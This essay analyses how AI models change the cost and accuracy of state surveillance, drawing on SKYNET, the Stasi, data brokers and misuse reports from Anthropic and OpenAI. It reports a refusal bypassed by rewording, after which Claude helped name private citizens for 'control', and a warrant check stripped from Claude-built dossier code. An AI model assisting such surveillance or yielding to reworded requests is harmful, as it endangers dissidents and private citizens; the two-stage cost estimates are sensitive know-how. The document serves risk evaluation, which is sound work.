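The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried a search of this kind well before today's language models. Its SKYNET programme looked for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistani mobile phone records. According to the agency's leaked slides, *skynet courier detection via machine learning*, analysts began with seven phones linked to known couriers. They then searched about 55 million "selectors" for phones with similar patterns of travel and use. Selectors identify phones and don't correspond exactly to people.

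The analysts held back each courier's phone in turn, trained a program on the others, and tested whether it could tell the held-back phone from 100,000 random phones. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to couriers. With the cut-off set to catch half of the couriers, the program wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones. The rate fell to 0.008% after the analysts added training examples from intelligence reports that mentioned couriers.

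At these rates, a search of 55 million phones would produce 99,000 false flags with the weaker version of the program and 4,400 with the better one. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) describes the larger figure as 99,000 people, but it is a number of phones. If 1,000 of the phones belonged to couriers, a number chosen only for illustration, the better version would flag 500 of them along with the 4,400 false flags, for a precision of about 10%.

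The measured rates are also very uncertain. A rate of 0.008% means eight phones out of 100,000, and recall measured on seven couriers could easily be wrong by 30 percentage points. According to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group said that there were too few known terrorists to train and test the program on, and that the results would be meaningless if the agency had used the same records for both. His first criticism still holds, but the second largely does not, because the slides show that the analysts tested each courier's phone with a program that hadn't been trained on that phone.

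The analysts called their findings preliminary. Their slides are good evidence that the agency tried to search a whole country's phones for a handful of people, but they don't establish that it killed or detained anyone because they were wrongly flagged.

### The wrong person and the wrong label

SKYNET apparently flagged Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as a potential target, Nextgov reports. He often travelled to conflict areas for his work, so his phone may well have moved around like a courier's. If so, the program tracked the right person but misclassified him. Deanonymization can fail in the opposite way, when a post really does call for an illegal protest but a model attributes it to someone who didn't write it.

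The false positive rate in the example of 10 million people measures wrong labels, while $M$ and $F$ in the deanonymization formula count wrong names. A government that starts from anonymous posts can make both kinds of mistake, so testing only one step will underestimate the total error.

Wrong names are easier to recognise as errors, because either someone wrote a post or they didn't. They also tend to belong to real people. In Wen and Li's study, when the right person appeared in the search results but the model failed to choose them, it named another specific person 82% of the time.

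Wrong labels are harder to count because governments decide who is a dissident. If officials extend the term to anyone who shares a protest song, thousands of false positives become correct even though the model hasn't changed. Anyone testing how well a model identifies dissidents has to define the term first.

Error rates also depend on whether testers count by claim or by person. Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, describes a study in which an agent compiled long files on about 140 volunteers. A detailed check of 20 files found that about 3% of the claims were false, yet almost 97% of the participants found at least one mistake in their own file. These figures are compatible because a file with 100 claims, each with an independent 3% chance of being false, has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. Some errors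 were harmless, such as mistaking a cat's Facebook page for the profile of a participant's sister, but others could have damaged someone's reputation.

### Whether false positives protect people

Critics of mass surveillance sometimes argue that so many false positives make it useless. This is a good argument in a country with independent courts. A judge shouldn't convict someone on a 33% chance of guilt, and may refuse even to authorise a search. False positives can also use up investigators' time. If the police in the example could investigate only 1,000 of the 14,990 people on the list, and couldn't rank them, they would reach about 330 of the 10,000 dissidents.

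A list that is 33% correct is still very useful to the police. They would have to question about 1,000 people chosen at random to find one dissident, but only about three from the list. They may also be able to rank the names by the model's confidence. For the six strongest setups that Wen and Li tested with web search, keeping only the answers that the model rated as highly confident raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. The dissidents' main protection in the example is the model's low recall, which leaves 5,000 of them undetected. The 9,990 false positives mostly put more people in danger.

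A repressive government can also decide how much evidence it needs, and most of the harm from its mistakes falls on the people it wrongly detains. According to the Xinjiang bulletin, officials locked up two thirds of the people flagged in one week. Such a government may even benefit from errors, because unpredictable arrests can strengthen the chilling effect.

If the police arrest loyal citizens as often as opponents, people gain little by staying loyal, and some may turn against the government. In Xu's theory, surveillance is also valuable to dictators because it gives them accurate information. A repressive government would therefore probably prefer a precise list, but it might not wait for one before making arrests.

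A surveillance threshold shouldn't require the precision that a court would want, because that would exclude models that are already accurate enough for the governments most likely to misuse them. Evaluators should report recall and the false positive rate separately, along with the population size and base rate they assume. Assessors can then estimate how many people a government would wrongly flag, and count them as part of the harm.

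## Cost per monitored person

Error rates matter less to a government that can pay people to check a model's answers, because the checkers can correct many of its mistakes. Cost also limits how many people a government can monitor. Following someone used to take so much labour that the police followed only a few suspects, which left everyone else some privacy even without a law to protect it. If a model does the same work cheaply, that privacy can disappear without any change in the law. Cost per monitored person is therefore a natural unit for a surveillance threshold, though it is hard to determine.

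### The price of following a car for 28 days

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. All nine justices of the US Supreme Court agreed, but for different reasons, that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". He said that watching a car for four weeks would have taken a large team and several vehicles, but he gave no figures.

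In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) priced an FBI agent at $50 an hour, including benefits. They assumed that following someone secretly takes five agents, placed so that one can always keep up whichever way the target turns.

| Method | Average cost per hour | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents in five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $168,000 |
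| Two agents in a car, following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| Phone location from T-Mobile | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $1.19 | $800 |
| GPS device on the car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $0.04 | $30 |

The beeper requires three fewer agents but still needs two on duty around the clock. The GPS device needs agents only to fit and remove it, and that work accounts for $200 of the $240 cost.

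Bankston and Soltani propose a rule of thumb that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth or less of the same surveillance without it. GPS tracking costs about 1/295 as much as following a beeper, so it easily counts as a violation. Beeper tracking doesn't, because it cut the cost of a five-car pursuit by a factor of only 2.6. This result agrees with the Supreme Court, which had allowed beeper tracking on public roads in the 1980s, but the agreement isn't independent evidence for the rule because Bankston and Soltani derived it from these cases.

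One objection is that the rule punishes the police for being efficient. The rule's proponents reply that efficiency is welcome, but that a radical increase in police power requires new legal limits. They also concede that a factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. A more practical weakness is that the rule compares each technique only with the previous generation of technology. Two successive techniques that each cut costs by a factor of eight would both pass, although together they would make surveillance 64 times cheaper. A frontier framework could avoid this by using a fixed baseline, as OpenAI does with the tools available in 2021.

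Their best illustration compares the number of agents needed with the number available. At the time of the ruling, the FBI had about 3,000 GPS devices in use. Following that many targets with five agents each would take 15,000 agents, but the bureau had 13,785. This understates the gap because it assumes that agents work around the clock. If each agent works a 50-hour week, keeping five on duty at all times takes about 17 agents per target, so 3,000 targets would need roughly 50,000 agents.

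The figures leave out the cost of equipment and of reading the location records. That is reasonable for one suspect, but reading the records becomes a large part of the work when the police track thousands of people.

### Staff and informants in East Germany

The Stasi is the obvious historical comparison because it did nearly everything by hand. The BStU, the agency that used to keep its files, counted 91,015 full-time employees by 1988, or about one for every 180 inhabitants. There was one informant for about every 90 citizens, according to the Bundesarchiv's *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS*. A 2008 study raised the usual estimate of the number of informants from 174,000 to 189,000, as DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported.

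These ratios overstate how closely the Stasi watched people, because its employees included bodyguards and passport inspectors. Only about 12,000 to 13,000 officers ran informants, according to Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi records. That is one officer for roughly every 1,300 people. An officer working 2,000 hours a year would have had about an hour and a half for each of them.

In *The Stasi at Home and Abroad* (Spiekermann, 2014), the historian Gary Bruce describes Perleberg, an outlying district with 18 operational officers and about 600 informants for some 90,000 people. In 1987 the officers held 2,787 meetings with informants, who wrote more than 5,000 reports. That averages about 155 meetings and at least 280 reports per officer. Even so, at least 40% of the district's monitoring operations in the late 1980s began with opened mail or with tips from people outside the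 informant network, such as factory managers and school principals.

The BStU writes that the Stasi's workforce made "total surveillance" of East German society possible. Jens Gieseke, another historian in Spiekermann's collection, calls the idea of total penetration misleading. The Stasi concentrated on preventing escapes, watching the economy and checking the loyalty of officials, and it let most workers grumble. In the village of Dabel, it failed for years to discover who had painted hostile graffiti, though a historian later identified 46 informants among the villagers. The local figures support Gieseke, because 18 officers could not have closely watched 90,000 people.

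A staffing ratio therefore measures effort, not how many people the effort reaches. It is still a useful comparison for AI because it shows where labour ran short. A model could easily read 5,000 reports in Perleberg. It could not have replaced the informants, who heard things nobody wrote down, though people now type many of the conversations that informants once had to overhear.

### Four different costs

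"Cost per person" can refer to at least four quantities, and they can differ by a factor of thousands.

| Unit | Costs included | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person scanned | Data, computing and software for one search | Everyone searched |
| Cost per target correctly found | The same, plus human review of the people flagged | Targets correctly found |
| Cost per person monitored for a year | Data, computing, software and review, repeated all year | People kept under observation |
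| Cost per person acted against | All of these, plus enforcement | People detained or otherwise punished |

Mass collection by the US National Security Agency shows that a surveillance programme can be cheap per person scanned but extremely expensive per target found. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls that the agency spent billions of dollars and struggled to show Congress results. The one example it gave was an $8,500 donation to al-Shabab, a Somali terrorist group, though it may have had reasons to keep other successes secret.

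Ball, who reported on the agency's leaked files for the *Guardian*, says a shortage of analysis limited the agency, which could collect far more than it could read. He argues that AI has removed this limit and that pervasive surveillance is now "a matter of policy and budget priorities alone". If he is right, the size of the budget matters a great deal, but few costs for automated monitoring have been published.

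Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per profile to run their agent, which is the best measured figure. The agent named about two thirds of the people correctly, so each correct name cost between $1.50 and $6. The two costs are close only because everyone in the test was a target with an identity to find. In a search for rare targets, most of the money is spent on people who aren't targets.

### Searching 10 million people in two stages

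Suppose again that a government searches 10 million people for 10,000 dissidents, at a price of $2 per person. The price comes from the range that Lermen and colleagues reported for naming the owner of an account, and the other figures are invented. Recognising a dissident is a different task, so $2 is only a rough price for examining one person carefully.

Scanning 10 million people at $2 each costs $20 million. If 10,000 of them are dissidents and the search has a recall of 50%, it finds 5,000 of them at a cost of $4,000 each, which is 2,000 times the cost of scanning one person.

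The government can spend much less per dissident found by running a cheap filter first. Suppose a simpler program screens everyone for one cent each, or $100,000 in total, and keeps 100,000 people, including 8,000 of the dissidents. The $2 model then examines only those 100,000 people, for another $200,000, and finds half of the 8,000 dissidents. The search finds 4,000 dissidents for $300,000, or $75 each.

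In general, if $N$ people include $T$ targets, the filter costs $c_1$ per person, keeps $K$ people and has recall $r_1$, and the careful model costs $c_2$ per person and has recall $r_2$, then

$$\text{cost per target found} = \frac{N c_1 + K c_2}{T\, r_1 r_2}$$

Without the filter, the cost is $N c_2 / (T r_2)$. The filter therefore lowers the cost per target whenever

$$\frac{c_1}{c_2} + \frac{K}{N} < r_1$$

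In the example, the left side is 0.015 and the right side is 0.8, so the filter easily lowers the cost per target. It would do so even if it kept only 2% of the dissidents, but the government would then find only 100 people, at $3,000 each. Measured only by cost per target, this would be an improvement on finding 5,000 people at $4,000 each, so the threshold must also include a minimum recall.

The filter also misses some targets. Scanning everyone with the $2 model finds 1,000 more dissidents but costs $19.7 million more, or $19,700 for each extra dissident found. A government might pay that to find a few leaders of an armed group, but probably not to find everyone who has shared a banned song.

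Lermen and colleagues saved money in a similar way. In their search of 89,000 Hacker News accounts, a cheap model picked one candidate from each shortlist of 100, and a more expensive model then examined only that match. To rank 5,000 proposed Reddit matches by plausibility, they used a tournament of about 37,500 comparisons instead of comparing all of the roughly 12.5 million pairs. Evaluators who multiply the price of the best model by the size of a population will therefore greatly overestimate what a competent attacker would spend.

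Human review adds to the cost. Suppose the $2 model also wrongly flags 5% of the 92,000 other people who passed the filter, producing a list of 8,600 names. If an officer paid $50 an hour spends two hours on each name, the review costs $860,000, almost three times as much as the computing. The cost per dissident rises from $75 to $290, assuming the officers recognise every dissident on the list.

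### A year of monitoring

Finding someone once is much cheaper than watching them for a year. The table gives an invented budget for monitoring 100,000 people.

| Component | Assumption | Yearly cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Bulk supply of messages and records | $50 |
| Computing | One $2 run a week | $104 |
| Software | $5 million a year, shared by 100,000 people | $50 |
| Human review | 15 minutes a week at $50 an hour | $650 |
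| Total before enforcement | | $854 |

Human review makes up about three quarters of this total. A 90% fall in the price of computing would reduce the total by only 11%, while a better model that halved the time officers spent on review would reduce it by 38%. The biggest savings would come if officers trusted a model enough to stop checking its output, whether or not it was accurate enough to justify that trust.

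The software cost per person depends heavily on how many people are monitored. The same $5 million system would cost $5,000 per person if the government watched only 1,000 people. Small police forces may therefore find automated monitoring expensive until they can share a system or rent one.

Enforcement can cost more than everything else. Suppose the government detains 1,000 of the 4,000 dissidents it found, at $20,000 each. Detention costs $20 million, while finding and reviewing the names cost $1.16 million. The total is $21,160 per detainee, and only about 5% of that is for finding and reviewing names. A cheaper model would hardly change the total, so prison space may limit repression more than the price of AI does.

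But governments have other ways to punish people. The Stasi often used *Zersetzung* ("decomposition"), secretly ruining people's reputations, careers and friendships, when arresting them would have been politically awkward. According to Stasi-Mediathek, officers had to write a detailed plan for each operation and have a senior official approve it. That took a lot of labour. Penalties that a computer system can apply automatically, such as refusing someone a travel permit, would take far less.

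### Why a threshold in dollars would be unstable

The result of the tenfold test for Lermen and colleagues' agent depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose a skilled investigator paid $50 an hour could identify any of the profiles in two hours, for $100. At $1.50 to $6 per correct name, the agent would be 17 to 67 times cheaper, well past the tenfold threshold.

If someone spends half an hour checking each of the 251 names the agent gave, the cost rises to between $29 and $34 per correct name, only about three times cheaper than the investigator. Wages for checking account for about $28 of that cost, so even with a free model, the agent would be ten times cheaper than the investigator only if each check took less than 11 minutes.

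The savings also depend on local wages. If the investigator earned $5 an hour, identifying someone by hand would cost $10, and the agent would be only 1.7 to 6.7 times cheaper, even with no checking. The same model would cross a tenfold threshold in a rich country but not in a poor one, even though the poor country's government might be more likely to use it against dissidents.

The price of data can have little to do with technology. In Bankston and Soltani's figures, T-Mobile charged the police 93 times as much as Sprint for 28 days of phone tracking, though both companies provided much the same information. That difference is far larger than the tenfold change said to mark a revolution in surveillance. A government that orders phone companies to hand over records for free pays even less. Commercial data brokers further complicate the comparison, because an agency may already have paid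 for their records for another purpose.

Model prices also change. The cost of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly in recent years, so the early 2026 figure of $1 to $4 is probably already too high for the same work. If the price halves every year, then after three years the $2 scan will cost 25 cents, and searching all 10 million people will cost $2.5 million instead of $20 million. A model that was below a dollar threshold at release could therefore cross it later without any change to the model.

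Developers could respond by using expected future prices or by reassessing old models every year. Reassessment would help with models a company still controls, because the company could add safeguards or withdraw access. It would do little about models whose weights anyone can download, so before releasing those, the developer would have to consider what they will cost to run several years later.

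### Analyst-hours and budget shares

Counting analyst-hours, or hours of skilled human work whatever they cost, avoids most of these problems. In the example with half-hour checks, an investigator needs two hours per correct name by hand and about 33 minutes with the agent. The time falls by a factor of 3.6 in every country and at any model price. Evaluators could measure this saving by giving the same search to two groups of analysts, one with the model and one without, and recording how many hours each group needs to reach the same recall and false positive rate.

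The ratio can still mislead when little human work is left. Cutting a task from 60 hours to one hour saves far more labour than cutting it from one minute to one second, though both are sixtyfold reductions. The number of people a fixed team can monitor is a clearer measure, and it allows a rough comparison with the Stasi's officers. A hundred analysts who each work 2,000 hours a year could watch about 15,000 people at the 15 minutes a week assumed above, or 200,000 people at one hour a year each.

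Analyst-hours leave out the cost of data and computing, which may be the main obstacle for a small group. They also count an experienced investigator's hour the same as a new recruit's, so a test has to specify who the analysts are. A model that lets recruits do an investigator's job could greatly expand a police force's abilities even if it saved no hours.

The system's cost as a share of the security budget shows whether a particular government could afford it. The monitoring programme in the table costs $85.4 million a year, which is 8.5% of a $1 billion security budget but 85% of a $100 million one. This measure accounts for differences in wealth better than a fixed dollar figure does, and it suits a threat scenario that names a type of government.

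Cost per monitored person works less well as a test of a model, because many security budgets are secret and a developer can't know in advance which governments will use its model. Governments can also spend more when they feel threatened. East Germany kept paying for the Stasi's huge staff until the end of the 1980s, by which time it could no longer give its people the modest prosperity it had promised.

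## What AI adds to existing state tools and data brokers

A model makes surveillance cheaper only if it improves on what a government or company already uses. Security services had databases, informers, phone records and commercial data long before language models, and many can now choose among several models too. A new model's uplift is the improvement it offers over all of these combined.

### One model against four baselines

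To measure uplift, an evaluator has to hold the team, the task and the time constant. Let $Y(b)$ be the number of people a team correctly finds in a month, at a fixed false positive rate, using baseline tools and data $b$. The uplift from adding a model $m$ is

$$U(m \mid b) = Y(b + m) - Y(b)$$

The table gives invented results for 20 analysts who are searching for 1,000 people.

| Baseline | Found without the new model | Found with it | Uplift |
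|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts with a search engine | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| The same, plus purchased data | 40 | 140 | 100 |
| The same, plus the state's own records | 120 | 300 | 180 |
| The same, plus another developer's model | 280 | 300 | 20 |

The model adds more when the team has more data for it to read. It adds little if the team already has a similar model. Real results may not follow this pattern, but a well-equipped team can gain more than a poorly equipped one.

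The baseline also makes a large difference in real tests. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), models estimated the locations of 6,000 photographs. The median error was 37 km for Claude Mythos Preview and 385 km for Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. On a similar task with different pictures, the best players of the online game GeoGuessr had a median error of 151 km, compared with 1,714 km for players in a much lower division. Mythos Preview therefore offers far more uplift to an amateur than to an expert.

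The gap between the models almost disappeared when they had to locate the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from a week of posts. Mythos Preview's median error was 20.1 km and Kimi K3's was 26.4 km, compared with 727 km for guessing New York for every user. Anthropic suspects the gap would have been larger if it had not limited web searches, and says none of these tests measured uplift directly.

Uplift can take three forms. A model saves labour if a team gets the same result in fewer hours. It replaces skill if people without the usual training can get that result. It extends reach if the team can observe people it could not previously have observed with any staff it could afford. As one indication of the possible labour saving, Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes in another of Anthropic's tests to analyse a typical 37,000-word set of invented social media posts, which a person would need about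 two and a half hours just to read.

### The marginal-risk argument

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) makes the best-known case for measuring AI risk against a baseline. It argues that models with downloadable weights, which critics feared would help criminals, should be judged by their marginal risk, the risk they add to what existing technology already makes possible. For example, a model that repeats facts about a virus from Wikipedia adds little risk.

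Kapoor and colleagues adapted six steps from computer security to assess how much risk open models add. An analyst describes the threat and the attacker's resources, then establishes how much of the harm happens without open models and how society already defends against it. The analyst next looks for evidence that open models make the harm worse, asks how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. They stressed that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but that it can't show a higher risk on its own.

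When they tried the method themselves, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws but considerable for making sexual images of real people without consent. Such judgments can become outdated quickly. Two and a half years later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, largely because the model could find and exploit software flaws, though Astra isn't an open model.

Surveillance wasn't among the kinds of misuse they surveyed, and it is hard to fit into the step about defences. Spam filters and police forces work against scammers, but the main defences against a security service are courts, warrants and privacy laws, which the government may be able to change or ignore.

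Later critics mostly object to how companies have used the idea. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six companies' frameworks allowed for some comparison with competitors' models, which could let a company weaken its safeguards because a rival's were already weak. They point out that an airline could hardly ask a regulator for looser rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. They also doubt that companies know enough about one another's models to weaken safeguards safely on this basis, and warn that small increases in risk could accumulate unnoticed.

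*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes the same criticism of post-AI baselines, which include the most dangerous models already available. A pre-AI baseline, such as the 2021 tools in OpenAI's biological weapons threshold, leaves them out. The definition of uplift shows how the small increases accumulate. If $b_0$ is the pre-AI baseline and each new model joins the baseline for the next, the uplifts of $n$ models add up to the whole change:

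$$Y(b_n) - Y(b_0) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} U(m_i \mid b_{i-1})$$

A company that measures only the risk from its own models will miss the total risk from all companies. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. *Marginal risk is BS*, a blog post, adds that a developer can make the measured increase from each release smaller by releasing models more often in smaller steps.

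These objections don't refute Kapoor and colleagues, who wanted analysts to state their baseline and never proposed that companies always choose the most convenient one. A surveillance threshold needs both a fixed pre-AI baseline, to show whether models have become dangerous, and a post-AI baseline, to show how much one company's safeguards can still achieve.

### What governments can already buy

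Governments can buy a great deal of information about people without using a frontier model. A panel of outside advisers to ODNI (2022), the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, described the market for commercially available information, meaning data that anyone can buy, including foreign governments. One broker, LexisNexis, advertised more than 84 billion records from over 10,000 sources.

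Phone location data is the most striking example. Since a 2018 Supreme Court ruling, American police have generally needed a warrant to get a person's long-term location records from a phone company. But ODNI's panel found the same kind of information about millions of Americans openly for sale, and US agencies could buy it. Some of this data is easy to link to names. In 2019, before modern chatbots existed, the *New York Times* obtained 50 billion location points from more than 12 million phones and used public information to identify some of the phones' owners within minutes.

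Such data can be very cheap. In 2023, researchers at Duke University reported buying records on American military personnel for as little as 12 cents each. Lermen and colleagues spent $1 to $4 per profile to run their agent, about 8 to 30 times that price. The records and the agent serve different purposes, but an investigator who only wants a home address may have no reason to pay for the agent.

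The contracts and proposals the panel listed included social media alerts for the FBI and a tool for the Coast Guard to collect, translate and analyse open sources. But nobody had a full list of what the agencies bought, and the panel's first recommendation was to make one. An outside evaluator would find it even harder to establish a government's baseline.

Sania and colleagues studied more recent systems that add to that baseline, including Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain and Sfera in Russia. Recognising a licence plate or a face doesn't require a language model. Ball describes how US federal agencies could use bulk data they have legally bought to link an anonymous account to a name, for example if its owner once used it to log in to a delivery service. He gives a hypothetical example in which agencies do this to protesters.

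Analysis remains the bottleneck, as it was for the NSA. Experts cited by The Record say the volume of open-source information has overwhelmed the US government. ODNI (2024) warned that the growing supply of data, combined with better tools for analysing it, could threaten privacy even when each item seems harmless. A frontier model is therefore likely to help only a little with acquiring data and much more with making sense of it.

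### A national platform built by one consultant

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains the most detailed public evidence of governments using a frontier AI company's models for surveillance. It describes operations that Anthropic stopped between January and July 2026. The cases aren't a representative sample, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones from the misuse it had detected.

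In Mali, someone, probably an independent consultant, used a single Claude subscription to build a platform called Lakana 360 for the state intelligence service. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and collects call records, texts and calls. It can also produce a dossier on any phone number.

Claude clearly saved labour, since Anthropic calls it the project's "primary engineering workforce". But Anthropic doesn't estimate how many engineers or how much time the work would have taken without Claude. It is also unclear how much skill Claude replaced, because a consultant whom an intelligence service trusts with such a project may already be a capable engineer.

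The new reach is potentially enormous, but it isn't all due to Claude. The state's power over the phone networks mattered at least as much as the software. Governments can also buy interception systems from specialist companies, so Claude might mainly have helped the state get one sooner or for less money. The figure of 25 million counts SIM cards, and many people have more than one. Anthropic doesn't report how many dossiers the service requested, how accurate they were or whether they led to any arrests.

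The case also shows why a marginal-risk analysis should assess legal defences as a separate step. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records. Anthropic found that the warrant requirement had been removed from the component that writes the dossiers, at the operator's request. A human engineer could have made the same change, but might also have objected or told a journalist.

Anthropic banned the consultant, but only after the consultant had used Claude to build the platform. The platform still runs, on the government's own computers and with a different model, but this doesn't show that Claude's uplift was small.

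### An Iranian organisation's 6,388 profiles

Anthropic also banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked units that worked for Iranian security agencies. One, an organisation with seven departments and offices across the country, claimed to have watched and profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year.

That number is the organisation's own claim about its whole operation, not a measure of Claude's uplift. Anthropic doesn't say that Claude produced the profiles or how many the organisation completed in earlier years. Claude's documented work was narrower. The organisation used Claude to build an interface for a central case-management system and to analyse 155,216 tweets, from which it named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

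Reading those tweets at ten seconds each would take one person about 430 hours, so Claude could have saved a lot of labour. But researchers have long used ordinary software to map who interacts with whom on social media, and Claude might have saved far less for an analyst who already had such software. The description of the case does not show whether the 39 accounts were good choices or what happened to their owners.

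The other unit, in Qom, offers better evidence that AI replaced technical skill. It used Claude for its engineering work and built a malicious browser extension that collected the identities of social media users. The extension could have let the unit identify people it couldn't identify before, though Anthropic doesn't say how many people were exposed. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling but helped with many requests for software. Testers who count only refusals of openly abusive requests would miss most of this help.

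### Chinese offices and their analysts

The clearest claim about saved labour concerns a Chinese operation that gathered intelligence on religious groups, including Catholics, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong. According to Anthropic, a single office using an AI assistant produced thousands of investigations a month, work that had once occupied many teams of analysts.

If that is accurate, the saving is very large. But the detailed account doesn't give the earlier number of staff, or the length or quality of an "investigation". It describes one operator who ran four streams of work and filled in standard templates. If the investigations were short summaries of public web pages, producing thousands of them would be a much smaller achievement than producing thousands of reports that an experienced officer would accept.

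In another case, a probable government contractor automated daily briefings on dissidents and foreign media. The system processed 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day, which one person could easily read. Anthropic saw nothing new in the abilities involved, but found the case notable because the model had become part of the bureaucracy's routine.

An operation aimed at Uyghurs in Syria is much better evidence of AI replacing a human skill. The operator spoke no Arabic but used Claude to draft messages in the local dialect, translate replies as they arrived and keep up an attempt to recruit informants over several days. Claude did the work of a linguist for this operator, but the uplift for China as a whole was probably smaller, because its security services can employ Arabic speakers. Anthropic reports no successful recruitment.

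Claude's refusals had mixed results. It declined several of the most serious requests in the Syrian operation, including help with covert interrogation. In another case, a police academy student got past a refusal by rewording the request, and Claude then helped name ten private citizens for "control", which could mean close monitoring or a coercive interview. Officers could have chosen ten people by hand, so Claude added little to their reach in this case, though its help could still cause harm.

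In *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Sabin, 2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The cases support him, since nearly all the targets belonged to groups that these governments had long watched. But lower costs can change which members of a group governments watch. A government that could once study only a movement's leaders may now study its ordinary members too. The religious affairs operation covered people from cardinals to private citizens, though Anthropic can't show that the private citizens would otherwise have escaped notice.

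All the surveillance cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, and none involved the stronger Fable or Mythos models. This is good evidence that useful help with surveillance doesn't require the most capable model available. It doesn't show that stronger models would add nothing, because their absence may be due to tighter safeguards, higher prices or misuse that went undetected.

### What OpenAI has found

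OpenAI's disclosures mostly describe help with paperwork for surveillance projects. *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes users who asked for sales pitches and for help debugging a protest-monitoring tool that ran on other companies' models. *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who wanted a proposal for a system that would warn the authorities when "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs travelled. OpenAI couldn't confirm that anyone had built it. In *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), banned users again sought help designing social media monitoring systems.

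Help with drafting a proposal can save an official several hours without adding to what the state can see. Two other users in the 2025 cases did seek new information, asking ChatGPT who had organised a petition in Mongolia and who funded an account critical of China. ChatGPT returned only public material, which answered neither question. OpenAI thought the activity looked like individuals using a chatbot on their own rather than an institution adopting one.

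OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a much larger staff than the single office Anthropic described. A user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign to silence critics at home and abroad. The reports described 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, and Chinese AI models run locally for tasks such as monitoring and profiling. AI seems to have supplemented this large workforce without replacing it. The evidence comes from one person's reports to superiors, which may exaggerate, although OpenAI found online activity that matched some of the claims.

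The same user asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user returned with a progress report suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. For that task, ChatGPT must have added little to the other tools available. But the campaign spread propaganda and attracted very few viewers, so it is weak evidence about surveillance, where an operator might need more capable help.

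Klein told Sabin that some people had moved to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards became too much trouble. That suggests the alternatives are good enough to use, but it doesn't show that they are equally good, because people who lose access to the best tool usually settle for the next best.

### Which actors gain most

A rich state with mature systems gains from AI mainly by saving labour. It already has engineers, linguists and legal access to phone networks, but it may hold far more data than its analysts can read, and a model can work through the backlog.

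A poorer state may have the same legal power over its phone companies but too few engineers to use it. A substitute for their skill can then let the state carry out surveillance it couldn't before, as may have happened in Mali. The state still needs computers, network equipment and people to act on the results. The right baseline for measuring what AI adds there is often a surveillance system from a foreign supplier, at the price the supplier would charge.

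Contractors could spread the uplift furthest because one supplier can serve many governments. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a commercial intelligence company. The user was building a platform to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, demographic group and political leaning. The project was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real people. Claude may have made the product cheaper or better, but the company was already offering closely matching capabilities without it, according to a leaked brochure that journalists reported on in 2023.

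A private group, such as a criminal gang or a network of stalkers, usually can't compel a phone company to hand over records. But it can buy data, and a model could do the work of the investigators it lacks. Duke University research cited by ODNI's panel found that three of ten major brokers advertised the ability to identify American military personnel, and warned that criminals could use such data to profile judges and prosecutors. AI could give such a group the largest relative uplift of all, since it starts with so little. But a gang can't watch a whole country or run prison camps, so it would probably cause less total harm than a government could.

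### Whether strong surveillance leaves little to gain

AI may add least to data collection in the states that already watch their citizens most closely. A government that already records every call can't record more of them with a better model, and the Xinjiang platform worked on a huge scale without one.

The claim is much weaker for analysis. Anthropic expects models to let well-resourced agencies use data they already hold but have never had enough analysts to examine. A stronger collection system then increases the uplift, as in the invented table above. Chinese offices also appear often in these disclosures, which suggests that officials in a strong surveillance state find the models useful. This is only modest evidence, because people use chatbots for convenience even when the benefit is small.

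A small percentage gain in productivity can be a large absolute gain for a big agency. Suppose a model makes each of an agency's 10,000 analysts 20% more productive and makes a lone consultant ten times as productive. The agency gains the equivalent of 2,000 extra analysts, while the consultant gains the equivalent of nine extra consultants. Under a threshold based only on relative uplift, the consultant would be the greater concern, even though the agency could probably harm far more people.

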